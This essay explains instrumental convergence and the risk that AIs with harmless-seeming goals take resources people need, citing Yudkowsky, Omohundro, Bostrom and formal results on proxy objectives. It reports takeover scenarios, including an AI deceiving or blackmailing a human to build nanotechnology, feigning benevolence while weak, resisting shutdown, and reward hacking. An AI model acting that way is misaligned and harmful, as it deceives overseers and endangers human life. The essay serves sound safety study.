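# Instrumental convergence and the danger of harmless-looking goals that take resources from human life

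## The claim and Yudkowsky's atoms example

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different goals tend to pursue some of the same intermediate aims, such as staying in operation and gathering resources, because those aims help with almost any goal. Writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) use the thesis to explain how a machine could endanger people without having any goal that concerns them. Suppose a very capable AI has the task of proving a theorem or making paperclips. Neither task is harmful in itself, but proofs take computers, paperclips take metal, and both take energy and land, some of which people need in order to live. If the AI can do more of its task by taking those resources, and nothing in its goal counts against taking them, people could die as a by-product.

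The best-known statement of this danger comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky (2006), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*. Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI, worked at the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He wrote that an AI neither hates you nor loves you, but "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else". People usually quote this sentence alone, but in the chapter it concludes an argument that depends on premises the sentence doesn't include.

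### Goals, objectives and indifference

A *final goal* is something an agent pursues for its own sake, and an *instrumental goal* is something it pursues because that helps with a final goal. An agent here is anything that chooses actions by their expected results, whether a person, a company or a program. If someone wants a plane ticket so that she can see her sister, getting the ticket is an instrumental goal, and she would drop it if her sister came to her instead.

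For machines, researchers usually write the final goal as an *objective*, also called a utility function, which is a rule that gives every possible outcome a score. A *maximiser* is an agent that picks the action with the highest expected score, meaning the average over possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. In symbols, if U is the objective and π is a plan, a maximiser picks the π that makes E[U | π] largest. An agent is *indifferent* to something if its objective gives the same score whatever happens to that thing. Indifference in this sense is a property of the scoring rule and doesn't imply coldness or boredom. For example, a rule that counts only paperclips gives the same score to a world with a million paperclips and eight billion people as to one with a million paperclips and no people.

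Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an article from about 2016 on a reference site for AI safety, introduces convergence with a thought experiment in which you land on a distant planet and find a huge structure of metal pipes and superconducting cables. You would conclude that somebody built it even if you had no idea what it was for, because moving matter and energy efficiently serves so many purposes. Diamonds and paperclips have almost nothing in common, but the best way to carry power to a diamond factory is probably also the best way to carry it to a paperclip factory.

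The article then gives a rough definition. It considers every computer program between 20 and 1,000 bits long that could serve as a workable objective, and the plan that would best achieve each one. If at least 90 per cent of those plans fall into some class, such as "plans that transport energy efficiently", the class is instrumentally convergent. Arbital acknowledges that the 90 per cent is arbitrary and that the test comes down to whether "in an intuitive sense it sure looks like" that many goals would agree. The definition therefore explains what the thesis means but doesn't prove it.

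A maximiser can take resources without having any appetite for them. It plans to take them when doing so raises its score, and not otherwise. Similarly, airline passengers buy tickets because they want to get somewhere, not because they have an inborn urge to buy tickets.

Convergence is a default, with exceptions. Someone to whom a particular oak is precious will not cut it down for timber, even if many other goals would have given them a reason to. Similarly, an AI whose objective gave enough weight to human life would not kill people to use their atoms. On Arbital's account, the thesis describes the whole range of possible agents, and it implies that designers who want an AI without this tendency would have to build one deliberately. It does not predict what any particular laboratory will build.

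### Why intelligence would not correct the goal

The *orthogonality thesis*, named by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. For example, a machine could be superb at finding ways to achieve its goal, even if that goal is to make paperclips. The name is a metaphor from geometry, where a point's position along one axis of a graph doesn't determine its position along another axis at right angles to it.

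A paperclip maximiser that considered rewriting its goal would judge the change by how many paperclips it expected to result. Many people's first reaction is that a really intelligent machine would notice how silly its goal was, but this machine would have no standard by which the goal was silly. Yudkowsky's 2006 chapter answers a slightly different worry, that an AI able to edit its own code would throw off the goals its makers had given it. Being able to change a goal is no reason to change it. He wrote that he would refuse a pill that made him enjoy killing, because he now prefers that people not die.

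This claim draws on Yudkowsky's view of how much minds can differ. He asks the reader to imagine a map of all possible minds, with every human inside one tiny circle. He suggests that two AI designs might have less in common with each other than you have with a petunia. We expect intelligent beings to share our concerns because the only ones we have met are humans, and evolution gave us all much the same machinery. He thinks we can't use that experience to predict what other kinds of minds would care about.

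Moral internalism, the view that nobody can truly recognise a moral truth without being moved to act on it, is a serious philosophical rival to the orthogonality thesis. If internalism is right, and any good enough reasoner can discover moral truths, then a sufficiently intelligent machine might become decent through reasoning alone. Yudkowsky regards internalism as false, but his pill argument does not settle the matter, because an internalist can reply that a perfect reasoner would already have the right preferences before being offered the pill. Still, the orthogonality thesis is only that clever machines with worthless goals are possible, and it leaves open how likely anyone is to build one.

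### What comes before the atoms sentence

Yudkowsky's draft of the chapter is dated 31 August 2006. Oxford University Press published the chapter in 2008 in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a volume edited by Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković. The sentence about atoms is in the ninth section, after a discussion of how quickly a mind running on computer hardware could get things done.

Physics, Yudkowsky argues, allows a brain that runs a million times faster than ours, at which speed a year of thinking takes 31 seconds. A mind like that would have every reason to acquire tools faster than human hands. He sketches one way it might go about it:

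- The AI works out how proteins fold, so that it can design proteins to do particular jobs.
- It emails DNA sequences to commercial laboratories, which make the molecules and ship them.
- It finds one person with an internet connection and pays, blackmails or deceives that person into mixing the vials.
- The proteins form a crude molecular machine that takes instructions, perhaps as sound from a speaker attached to the beaker.
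- That machine builds a better one, and so on up to molecular nanotechnology: machinery that assembles things from individual atoms and molecules.

He estimates that the whole sequence would take about a week. He also says that he thought up the scenario himself, and that he might find a better route if he had thousands of years to think.

Yudkowsky goes on to say that an AI with such machinery would not need robot armies or economic pressure. It could rearrange all the matter in the solar system to suit its objective, which would kill us unless it chose among the arrangements specifically by their effects on living things. The remark about atoms comes after this, and in context it means that if an AI has nearly complete control over matter and its objective does not include people, it needs no ill will to destroy us. Quoted alone, the remark sounds like a claim about AI in general, which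 Yudkowsky did not make.

Yudkowsky had warned against a claim of that kind earlier in the chapter, calling it the giant cheesecake fallacy. His example is the argument that a superintelligence (an AI that far outperforms the best humans in practically every field) could bake cheesecakes the size of cities, so the future will be full of enormous cheesecakes. This goes from what the AI could do to what it will do without explaining why it would do it. He applied the warning to pessimists as well, since the argument that a powerful AI could wipe out humanity, so we must never build one, omits the same step. The atoms sentence is best read as his attempt to supply the missing reason without assuming that the AI wants to kill people. A process that reshapes everything within reach will reshape people too, unless something in its target protects them. He says much the same of natural selection,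 which is not friendly and does not hate you, but will not leave you alone.

### Bodies, or what bodies depend on

Taken literally, the sentence is about human bodies as raw material. This reading is memorable but easier to attack, because an AI being able to use something doesn't make using it a good plan. In Arbital's example, a $20,000 seat to San Francisco would get you there, but buying it would be foolish if someone else sells one for $400. Similarly, the atoms in people would have to be worth collecting even though rock is everywhere and doesn't flee or resist.

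A more general reading avoids this objection. People depend on sunlight, farmland, water, breathable air and a tolerable temperature, and all of these have other uses or stand in the way of other uses. An AI that took them for its own purposes could kill everyone even if it had no use for their atoms. *But why would the AI kill us*, an Effective Altruism Forum post about why an indifferent AI would destroy life on Earth, extends the argument in this way. It quotes the atoms sentence and then turns immediately to the energy stored in the biosphere, which animals get by eating plants and one another.

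Yudkowsky's own institute adopted the general reading within a few years. In the section "Indifference, Not Malice" of *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2010), Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues write that human survival requires scarce resources for which AIs may have other uses, and that this is a more plausible danger than the science-fiction one of robots rebelling out of resentment at their low status. Their example is energy rather than atoms. Superintelligent AIs with access to data networks and autonomous robots could harvest all the available solar, chemical and nuclear energy, and human survival would become unlikely if the AIs found uses for it that furthered their goals better than keeping people alive.

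That version is more careful than the slogan. It applies only if the machines already have the networks and the robots, and if supporting human life compares badly with the alternatives. The paper says less about why the machines would have dangerous goals. It says that many AIs will converge toward maximising some goal, and cites Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist who had argued in 2008 that acquiring resources helps with most goals. It adds the case, credited to a 2004 essay by Bostrom, of AIs that develop under evolutionary pressure. Selection would favour machines that put resources into copying themselves over machines that spent the same resources on looking after humans. The paper also predicts that unsafe AIs will imitate benevolence while they are weak, because a machine that its makers destroy cannot pursue any goal. If so, good behaviour early on would be poor evidence of safety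 later. When the paper was written, nobody knew how to build an AI with human-level intelligence, and it claims no great confidence that one would arrive within the next few decades.

### The exchange with Bryan Caplan

In March 2016 the economist Bryan Caplan published a point-by-point reply to Yudkowsky, who had asked him which of four statements he denied. The statement on instrumental convergence contains a new version of the atoms example. Yudkowsky wrote that a paperclip maximiser does not hate you, but that leaving you alive "represents an opportunity cost and a number of foregone paperclips".

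Opportunity cost is the economist's term for what you give up by not putting a thing to its best alternative use. The new wording improves on "It can use your atoms" because it explains why an AI would bother to use them. Compare one plan that leaves a person alone with another that is the same except that it uses that person's matter, land, or share of the sunlight to make paperclips. If the second plan yields even one more paperclip on net, it ranks higher under an objective that counts only paperclips. But if people can make those resources hard enough to take, the second plan yields fewer paperclips on net and the ranking reverses.

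Caplan replied "Agree" to this statement. He also agreed that AIs are not automatically nice, but found the rest of Yudkowsky's wording on orthogonality too full of jargon to judge. Yudkowsky held that AIs might gain capability very rapidly, end up far ahead of us, or both. Caplan saw no reason to find either prospect plausible, and thought that fellow economist Robin Hanson had won a long debate with Yudkowsky on the subject. He also complained, fairly, that calling something a "possibility" commits its author to nothing, and asked for a probability with a date.

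Caplan also rejected Yudkowsky's conclusion. He thought "not automatically nice" was a flimsy reason to worry about AIs, since no creature or group is automatically nice. The argument would need the stronger premise that AIs have a real chance of being *dangerously* un-nice. Caplan found that plausible only because governments would build such machines on purpose, and he feared those machines no more than he already feared un-nice governments.

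A reader named John pointed out a tension in this position in the comments on the post. If a paperclip maximiser would take people apart for paperclips, then a careless manufacturer could create a dangerous AI without any wicked government being involved. Caplan can resolve this only by holding that such a machine would be too weak to carry out its plans, or that nobody is likely to build one by accident. Yudkowsky, also in the comments, asked him to choose between almost exactly these options. He also conceded the point about probabilities, and said that he seemed to be planning for a horizon of 8 to 40 years, with little confidence in any particular date. The exchange mainly helps to locate the disagreement. An intelligent sceptic could accept the atoms example entirely and still reject the alarm, because the example does not bear on how powerful AIs will become.

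### Theorems, paperclips and a cure for cancer

Yudkowsky's example is one of a few similar ones. The oldest is probably from Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He suggested that a program designed to settle the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture related to prime numbers, might take over all of Earth's resources to build more powerful computers. The program's goal is purely mathematical, so it would need matter only for computation.

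The paperclip maximiser dates from 2003, when Yudkowsky mentioned it on a mailing list and Bostrom used it in his paper "Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence". In the example, an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips turns the Earth, and then more and more of space, into paperclips and the machines that make them. Bostrom has also pointed out that such an AI would have two reasons to get rid of people: their bodies contain atoms it could use, and they might switch it off. The second reason would remain even if the AI had all the matter it wanted. Bostrom does not expect this exact catastrophe, and chose an absurd goal to show that a goal need not be sinister to be dangerous.

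Nate Soares of MIRI and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, have each written about an AI tasked with curing cancer, which most people would call a good goal. Soares imagined it stealing resources, crowding out the living world with automated laboratories and kidnapping people for tests. Russell imagined it giving every human tumours, since trials on everyone would find a cure fastest. The laboratories would displace people because of the room and power they require. Giving people tumours is a different kind of harm, because the AI would be using them as a means to a goal that is about human beings.

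An AI can also cause harm by fulfilling an instruction too literally, which is easy to confuse with harm from its demand for resources. Yudkowsky's 2006 chapter gives an example in which programmers try to make an AI do what they mean by having it maximise their satisfaction with its code. A superintelligence might comply by rewiring the programmers' brains so that they felt as satisfied as a brain can feel, though Yudkowsky did not call this inevitable. An AI told to make people happy could go wrong in the same way. In both cases the AI sets out to alter people, and the fault lies in how its objective measures success. A better measure of happiness might fix the problem. A more exact count of paperclips would not make a paperclip maximiser safer, because its objective already measures paperclips well.

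Yudkowsky's most famous example of harm from literal fulfilment also involves harm from taking resources. In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard had proposed machines that learn to recognise human happiness from faces, voices and posture, and that treat this happiness as their reward. Yudkowsky asked whether a superintelligence built that way would fill the galaxy with molecule-sized pictures of smiling faces. It would then be fulfilling its goal literally and using a galaxy's worth of matter to do so. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) objected that Yudkowsky had confused reinforcement learning, a general framework that separates a machine's motives from its means, with one particular kind of neural network. By then he had also replaced the proposal with one in which people's expressions of agreement would help to teach the machine what happiness is. His objection is a reasonable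 defence of his own work, but it does less to remove the hazard, because a machine can still score well on a learned measure of happiness in ways that its teachers never saw and would have hated.

### The steps of the argument

In their *Philosophy Compass* review article *Artificial Intelligence*, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini present the broader argument about AI and power as a chain of claims: AI systems might seek power, they might obtain it, and catastrophe could follow. They stress that the argument holds only under certain assumptions. The argument about resources can be similarly divided into six steps.

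1. **The objective omits people.** The AI's score does not fall when people come to harm, or does not fall by enough to matter.
2. **Optimisation exploits the omission.** In searching for the highest score, the AI gives up things that carry no weight in the objective whenever this buys a little more of what does.
3. **Resources help.** More energy, matter, space and computing power would raise the score on almost any objective.
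4. **The demand has no natural stop.** There is no point at which the AI has enough and further resources cease to be worth taking.
5. **What people live on is within reach.** The AI's plans extend to the land, energy and materials that human life needs, and using them is worth the cost.
6. **Nothing makes the AI spare them.** No bargain, threat or law outweighs the gain, and neither does any remaining concern for people in the objective.

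The catastrophe requires all six claims to be true, so a critic needs to refute only one. A commenter on Caplan's post gave each of Yudkowsky's four statements a 50 per cent chance, multiplied them to get about 6 per cent, and concluded that we probably have nothing to worry about. But even a 6 per cent chance of everyone dying would be alarming. The multiplication is also sound only if each probability is estimated on the assumption that the earlier claims are true, and the 50 per cent figures mostly reflect the commenter's uncertainty.

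All six steps also assume great capability. Yudkowsky's chapter gives the AI molecular nanotechnology, and the 2010 paper gives it data networks and robots. Arbital adds that the AI must either understand that it is a program that achieves more with more computing power, or have learned the habit of acquiring computing power because doing so was rewarded in training. The article judged that machine learning in 2016 was well short of this, but that judgement no longer fits the agents of 2026. Even so, looking for extra computing power takes far less capability than seizing the world's farmland against human resistance. An AI with an unbounded objective and modest abilities might run up bills or take over some servers, and its owners could still turn it off.

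## How optimisation produces indifference to people

An objective that omits people contains no instruction to leave them as they are. A maximiser ranks plans only by their scores, and the present state of the world gets no extra credit for already existing. We therefore can't assume that a machine with no interest in human life will leave it alone, the way a neighbour with no interest in your garden leaves the garden alone.

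If an optimiser's objective gives no weight to something, the optimiser will accept even an enormous loss of it for a tiny gain, as with the single extra paperclip. Someone who cared even a little about what was being lost would at some point judge the loss too great.

Stuart Russell observed in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014) that when a system optimises over n variables but its objective depends on only k of them, it will often set the remaining variables to extreme values. The result may be very bad if we care about one of those variables. He compared this to the story of King Midas, in which "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want".

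For example, a program might run a fleet of delivery vans and score only arrival times. Driving speed and the drivers' hours of rest are not in the score, but both affect it. The program will raise speed to the vans' limit and cut rest to the minimum the roster allows, because the score includes no penalty for doing so. It will not repaint the vans, since their colour doesn't affect arrival times. Russell was right to say "often" rather than "always", because an omitted variable goes to an extreme only if moving it helps with something in the score.

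### Dividing 100 units of energy

Suppose an agent divides 100 units of energy between its own output (a) and people (h), who need 5 units to survive. If the agent maximises only a, it gives people nothing. The obvious fix is to include people in the objective with some weight w, so that the agent maximises a + wh.

An objective that gives some weight to people can still leave them with nothing. Suppose an agent divides 100 units of energy between people and output, and its score counts each unit as w if it goes to people and 1 if it goes to output. If w is below 1, moving a unit from people to output always raises the score, so the agent keeps doing it until people have none left. Even when w is 0.99, giving people all the energy scores 99 and giving them none scores 100. If w is above 1, people get everything. The agent would split the energy only by accident, when w is exactly 1 and every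 division scores the same.

Now suppose the agent's score is ln(a) + w ln(h), where ln is the natural logarithm. A logarithm rises more slowly as its input grows, so each extra unit of energy adds less to the score than the one before. The agent stops moving energy when an extra unit would add the same amount to either term, which happens when 1/a = w/h. Since a + h = 100, people get 100w/(1 + w) units. They need at least 5 to survive, so w must be at least 1/19, or about 0.053.

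| What the agent scores | Weight on people (w) | Units people get |
|---|---|---|
| a + wh | 0.5 | 0 |
| a + wh | 0.99 | 0 |
| ln(a) + w ln(h) | 0.01 | about 1 |
| ln(a) + w ln(h) | 1/19 | 5 |
| ln(a) + w ln(h) | 0.5 | about 33 |

Whether people survive depends on both the weight the objective gives them and the objective's shape. With one shape, a weight of 0.99 is still fatal, while with a logarithm 0.06is enough to keep them alive. Saying that an AI "cares about people a bit" therefore means little without also saying how its concern changes as they have less. With the logarithm, people's share never falls to exactly zero, but at a weight of 0.01 it is too small for them to survive.

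The shape also determines how much people get if the supply of energy grows. If both terms are logarithmic, people get a fixed fraction of the supply, so a weight of 0.01 would give them 99 units out of 10,000. But if the agent scores a + w ln(h), people get w units however large the supply becomes, so with a weight of 4 they would starve even when energy was abundant.

### A theorem about incomplete objectives

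Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out conditions under which leaving something out of an AI's objective is certain to do harm. In their model, a person cares about L attributes of the world and prefers more of each. The attributes compete for limited resources, and a constraint function that rises with every attribute determines which combinations are possible. Each attribute has a lowest possible value.

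The person can change the world only through a robot. The robot gets a *proxy objective*, which stands in for what its designers want but covers only part of it. In this model, the proxy covers J of the L attributes, with J smaller than L. The robot then changes the world step by step, passing only through possible states, until the proxy score is as high as it can go. The model assumes nothing else about how the robot works.

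Their example is a system that recommends content online. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and true utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four values can add up to at most 100, to represent users' limited attention and the limited space on a page. Well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers score only revenue and engagement. In the simulation, true utility rises, levels off and then falls. It ends up lower than it started whichever two attributes the designers pick. The highest possible true utility is 20, with 5 of each attribute. A system that maximises only two attributes gets about 7.07 of each and none of the others, for a total of about 14.1.

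Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove two main results about harm. The simpler one is that if the robot's optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its minimum there. If one of them were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to increase an attribute in the proxy, and get a higher score, so the optimisation would not have settled.

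This doesn't yet show that the final state is bad, as they acknowledge, because the missing attributes might not matter much. The stronger theorem concerns how bad things can get. Choose any level of true utility, however low. Whatever incomplete proxy the person picks, the robot will eventually push true utility down to that level or below, given two conditions:

- If you push the world far enough in any direction, it becomes either impossible or undesirable. Formally, the states that satisfy the resource constraint and are at least as good as any given level form a compact set, one that includes its boundary and does not run off to infinity.
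- At least one of the missing attributes can fall low enough.

Diminishing returns are the natural way to meet the compactness condition. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the *sensitivity* of an attribute as the utility gained per unit of shared resource spent on it. Under some technical assumptions, the condition holds if sensitivity shrinks towards zero as an attribute grows. The robot keeps making trades that were worthwhile at first, even after they become terrible.

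### Whether the theorem applies to human survival

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth (2026) accepts the simpler result but thinks the stronger theorem uses the wrong condition. One of his objections is that we can still end up better off if an attribute can't fall below some minimum. Suppose we care equally about happiness x and beauty y, neither can go below zero, and limited resources keep 2^x + 2^y at or below 20. An agent that maximises happiness alone ends with x at about 4.25 and y at zero, for a total value of about 4.25. This is a loss if the world began with 3 of each, but a gain if it began with 2 of each. In the second case, maximising happiness alone was better than doing nothing.

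He also objects that compactness excludes every utility function that limits how bad things can get. This exclusion is strange, because optimising a proxy can do serious harm with or without such a limit.

Neth proposes a replacement called Actual Balance. It requires that some attribute missing from the proxy is above its minimum today, and that any possible world in which that attribute is at its minimum is worse than today's. If both conditions hold, an agent that optimises the proxy all the way will make the world worse than it is today. This version needs only a ranking of outcomes from better to worse, without numerical values.

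Human survival clearly meets Neth's condition, because people are alive now and hardly anyone would accept human extinction in exchange for any quantity of paperclips. The existence of a floor isn't reassuring either, because the floor in this case is everyone being dead. The remaining weakness is that both Neth's argument and the original theorem describe where optimisation ends, but not how long it takes to get there or how much good it might do on the way.

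### Why stronger optimisation widens the gap

In a related pattern, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Economists call this Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who wrote about it in 1975. Neth's example is a university department that judges its research by the number of papers it publishes. At first the target makes researchers more productive, but later they flood the journals with variations on the same paper.

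The order in which an optimiser finds its gains partly explains its indifference to people. Some of the early gains come from cutting waste or giving up things that hardly matter. When those run out, the optimiser can raise its score only by sacrificing things that do matter, and with diminishing returns each sacrifice raises the score by less than the last.

Errors in the measure also matter more as the search gets stronger. Think of a plan's score as its true value plus some error. The top-scoring plan among ten ordinary ones is probably good, but the top-scoring plan among a billion may well be the one whose score is most inflated by error. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes how strong optimisation against a learned measure pushes a model towards outputs that were rare in the measure's training data, where superficial signs of quality dominate the score. *Optimal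 Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) constructs a simple case in which training on human feedback lowers the true rate of acceptable answers, even though the reward looked predictive during training.

According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), the effect of optimising a proxy harder depends on how common extreme values are in the true goal and in the proxy's error. If they are more common in the true goal, strong optimisation continues to help. As extreme errors become more common, further optimisation becomes useless and then harmful. Optimising a proxy harder therefore does not always make things worse, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions against assuming that it does.

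A single error in an agent's objective can still be enough to produce the worst outcome. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, imagine an agent that controls two switches at a railway junction, which gives four possible settings. People value three of them at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the fourth, in which two trains collide, at 0. The agent's objective gives the first three the same values but gives the collision 1.0. A maximiser would therefore cause a crash every time, while an agent that chose settings at random would cause one a quarter of the time.

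Cross and colleagues prove something similar for a world that varies continuously. For any test of agreement short of a perfect match, some objective will pass and still steer the world to the state people like least. They construct this objective by adding a very thin spike at the worst state, and admit that it is "not particularly natural". Their proof shows only that such objectives exist, not how likely training is to produce one.

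The theorem also extends to objectives that include everything people care about. Suppose an agent runs a restaurant, and its objective rewards both serving more meals and increasing customer satisfaction. The agent may still score highest by sacrificing satisfaction completely and serving as many cheap meals as possible. This is the same problem as the weight of 0.01 in the energy example. A complete objective guarantees only that the agent will reach a state where no attribute can rise without another falling, and some of those states may be terrible for people.

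In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) estimate how much information about human preferences an objective must contain to be safe when a very capable agent pursues it. They consider objectives that judge only outcomes and that the designers fix in advance. The number of bits required is roughly the number needed to identify one safe outcome, multiplied by the number of fallbacks needed in case that outcome is unattainable. For an agent that maintains a company's software, they suggest that describing one outcome might take terabytes and that the list of fallbacks might run to millions or billions.

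These figures are illustrations, and the proof behind them makes the severe assumption that learning how much people value one outcome reveals nothing about how much they value any other. In practice, learning that people dislike one kind of blackout reveals a good deal about how they value other kinds. Marklund and colleagues partly relax the assumption by grouping similar outcomes, and argue that the number stays very large, but they still treat the groups as unrelated to each other. Their "catastrophe" is also broader than human extinction, covering any result below a threshold set no higher than what an untrained agent could achieve.

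### When there is no trade-off

All these results depend on the things an objective scores competing with the things it leaves out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume this competition, because in their model increasing any attribute always uses up some of the shared resources. If people's needs didn't compete with the agent's output, an objective that ignored people would give the agent no reason to harm them.

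An objective that places no value on people for their own sake might still give the agent a reason to look after them. In the example with 100 units of energy, suppose that output now depends on human labour, so that the agent scores a^0.9 × h^0.1. The agent's best plan is then to give people 10 units, for the same reason that a farmer feeds a horse. This protection lasts only as long as people are useful. If machines take over most of the work and the exponents change to 0.97 and 0.03, people get 3 units, which is too little to survive on.

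One of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's two remedies rules out the trade-off by requiring the robot to keep everything missing from the proxy exactly as it found it. Any rise in the proxy score is then a real improvement, provided the proxy assigns the right values to the attributes it covers. But the robot must hold constant a long list of things that nobody has written down. The usual approximation is a general penalty on changing the world, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect will remain hard to make reliable.

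### When the objective can change

The other remedy lets the objective change. At regular intervals, the person looks at what the robot has done and either gives it a new proxy or switches it off. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that this is not enough on its own, because a badly behaved robot could destroy an enormous amount of something the proxy omits in return for a tiny gain. Against the worst possible robot, the person can do no better than switch it off immediately and gain nothing.

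The method assumes an efficient robot, which takes from the omitted attributes only what it can put into the scored ones. The person puts the most sensitive attributes into the proxy, lets the robot work briefly, and then revises the list. Each round makes the world better until the leading attributes are equally sensitive. This works only if the robot changes the world no faster than people can react and does not interfere with their revisions. If the robot also holds everything outside the proxy constant, and each round trades the most sensitive attribute against the least, the process ends in the best possible state.

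Neth points out that for this to work, the person must be able to measure every attribute, since any of them might need to enter the proxy at some stage, and must know how much each one currently matters. Someone who could do that would hardly need a proxy. He more modestly suggests stopping the optimisation when things start to get worse. That is sensible for test scores or publication counts, where the damage is slow and a new policy can undo it, but much less helpful when the damage is fast or permanent. Neth adds that an AI might not let people switch it off.

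In *If We Succeed* (2022), Russell argues that AI has always worked within a "standard model" in which designers give a system a fixed, known objective to optimise. He proposes building machines that are uncertain about the true objective instead, and in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* he calls this uncertainty crucial to making machines beneficial at any level of intelligence. Such a machine could not treat whatever its instructions leave out as worthless, because people might still want it. It would have a reason to ask before turning farmland into something else. Marklund and colleagues also think that asking questions and learning from feedback would reduce how much designers need to specify in advance, but they leave open under what conditions this would be enough to prevent a catastrophe.

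### When the search is weak

A weak optimiser with a bad objective is mostly harmless. Marklund and colleagues give the example of a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network, which would probably fall over and lie there. They argue that a bad objective leads to catastrophe only when the agent is capable enough to find the extreme plans that score best.

They also prove a more encouraging result, which they call Goldilocks' law. No matter how little designers can convey about human preferences, some proxy, optimised to a limited degree, will do better than an untrained agent, as long as untrained behaviours differ at all in how well they turn out. Too little optimisation achieves nothing, and too much causes a disaster. Developers already limit optimisation by keeping a model's behaviour close to that of an earlier version and by stopping its training early. Both methods hold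 an agent back from extreme plans, so it will also miss some very good ones.

It is less clear how strongly the systems people use optimise anything. Neth expects optimisation pressure in training to grow if developers keep scaling up computing power. Marklund and colleagues note that developers often stop training a model before releasing it, so it no longer learns. Such a model doesn't explicitly maximise an objective while in use, and Marklund and colleagues leave the question of when it could still behave as though it did to future work.

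## Why almost any goal gives a reason to acquire resources

An agent that is indifferent to people endangers them only if the things they live on are useful to it. The danger therefore depends on whether energy, matter and land help with most goals, including goals that seem to have little to do with them. One of the earliest detailed arguments that these resources do help is about a chess-playing robot.

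### Omohundro's chess robot

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that even an AI with a harmless goal would behave harmfully unless its designers took great care. The paper is usually dated to 2008, when it appeared in conference proceedings. He expected sufficiently advanced AIs of any design to have several "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless explicitly counteracted. These include drives to improve themselves, to protect themselves and their objectives, and to acquire resources and use them efficiently.

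*AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a ten-minute talk, lists the basic resources as space, time, free energy (energy that can do work) and matter. Having more of them helps a system achieve almost any goal, and nothing in a typical goal makes the system care whom it hurts in getting them.

*Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) describes a chess robot whose objective rewards winning as many games as possible against good players. More computing power would improve its play, and money would pay for chess books and tutors. Breaking into computers and robbing banks would help it win, and its objective contains no penalty for crime. Getting resources sooner would also help, because the robot could use them for longer and keep others from getting them first. Since most resources are in space, it would have a reason to explore space too.

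If someone else owns what the robot could use, the ways Omohundro lists to get it include trade, manipulation, theft and murder. The robot would also have a reason to develop better solar panels or fusion power, which could give it more energy without taking anything from anyone. Its objective permits every method on the list, but the list doesn't show which one the robot would choose. If it robs a bank, it may be unplugged, and then it couldn't win any more games. On this argument, the robot has a reason to want money, but whether it earns or steals the money depends on its abilities and its chances of getting caught.

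### Why extra resources rarely hurt

Behind the chess example is a simple fact about choice. Let F(R) be the set of plans an agent can carry out with resources R. If the agent gains more resources and can leave the extra ones unused, every plan in F(R) is still available, and some new plans may be too. The best plan in the larger set must score at least as well as the best plan in the smaller one. In symbols, if R′ includes everything in R, then

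max E[U | π] over F(R′) ≥ max E[U | π] over F(R).

For example, a program that searches for proofs can't do worse by having ten more computers, because it could always leave them switched off. The inequality holds whatever U rewards, so the argument covers many goals.

But the inequality only shows that extra resources do no harm once the agent has them. They help only if the best plan uses them, and the benefit may be smaller than what the agent gives up to get them. Having more can also hurt the agent when others react to it, as when a country's stockpile of weapons alarms its neighbours. Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018) note in *AGI Safety Literature Review* that convergent goals have exceptions of this general kind, where other agents' behaviour depends on an agent's goals or other properties. For example, an agent might change its own goals so that it always honours contracts, because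 others would then be more willing to deal with it.

### Bostrom's case for unlimited acquisition

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) generalized Omohundro's list into the thesis of instrumental convergence. Bostrom found the word "drive" misleading because it suggests an inner urge. Nobody has a drive to fill in a tax return, but doing so is a fairly convergent instrumental goal for people today, because not doing it causes trouble that interferes with nearly all their other goals.

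People usually gather far more than they need to survive, and Bostrom attributes much of this to social motives such as status and friendship. He thinks a superintelligence with no society to impress would still have reason to acquire more than the computing power needed to run its own mind, partly because the value of resources depends on what one can make from them. With mature technology, an agent could turn matter and energy into almost anything, including faster computers, backup systems and defences. Such projects could easily use more than one planet's worth of material.

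Resources would also become easier to get. Bostrom imagines a von Neumann probe, a spacecraft that builds copies of itself from whatever it finds. Once one such probe works, its copies could gradually colonise much of the observable universe with no further effort or resources from the agent that launched it, provided nobody else lives there. Very small benefits would then justify expansion. Even an agent that cared only about its home planet could use distant matter to defend the planet, or to build computers that worked out how best to run it.

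Impatience would not necessarily stop the expansion either. Suppose an agent values everything less the further in the future it is. If a probe will launch and gather resources about 100 million years from now, the agent discounts the resources gathered and the resources used to launch the probe by roughly the same factor, so the launch is still worthwhile.

This argument is about a superintelligence with no serious rivals. Bostrom accepts that gathering more resources may often not be worth the effort for an agent that can't easily extract them or turn them into something useful. An agent that arrives late may find that competitors have taken everything. Bostrom also says we don't fully understand the strategic questions an agent would face if it suspected that equally powerful agents exist.

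Bostrom also infers what agents will do from what would help them achieve their goals. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that this doesn't follow, because agents usually care about several things at once. Thorstad has plenty of uses for money, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. An agent that does pursue resources may also stop well short of endangering humanity, just as most people want a salary but very few want to rule the world.

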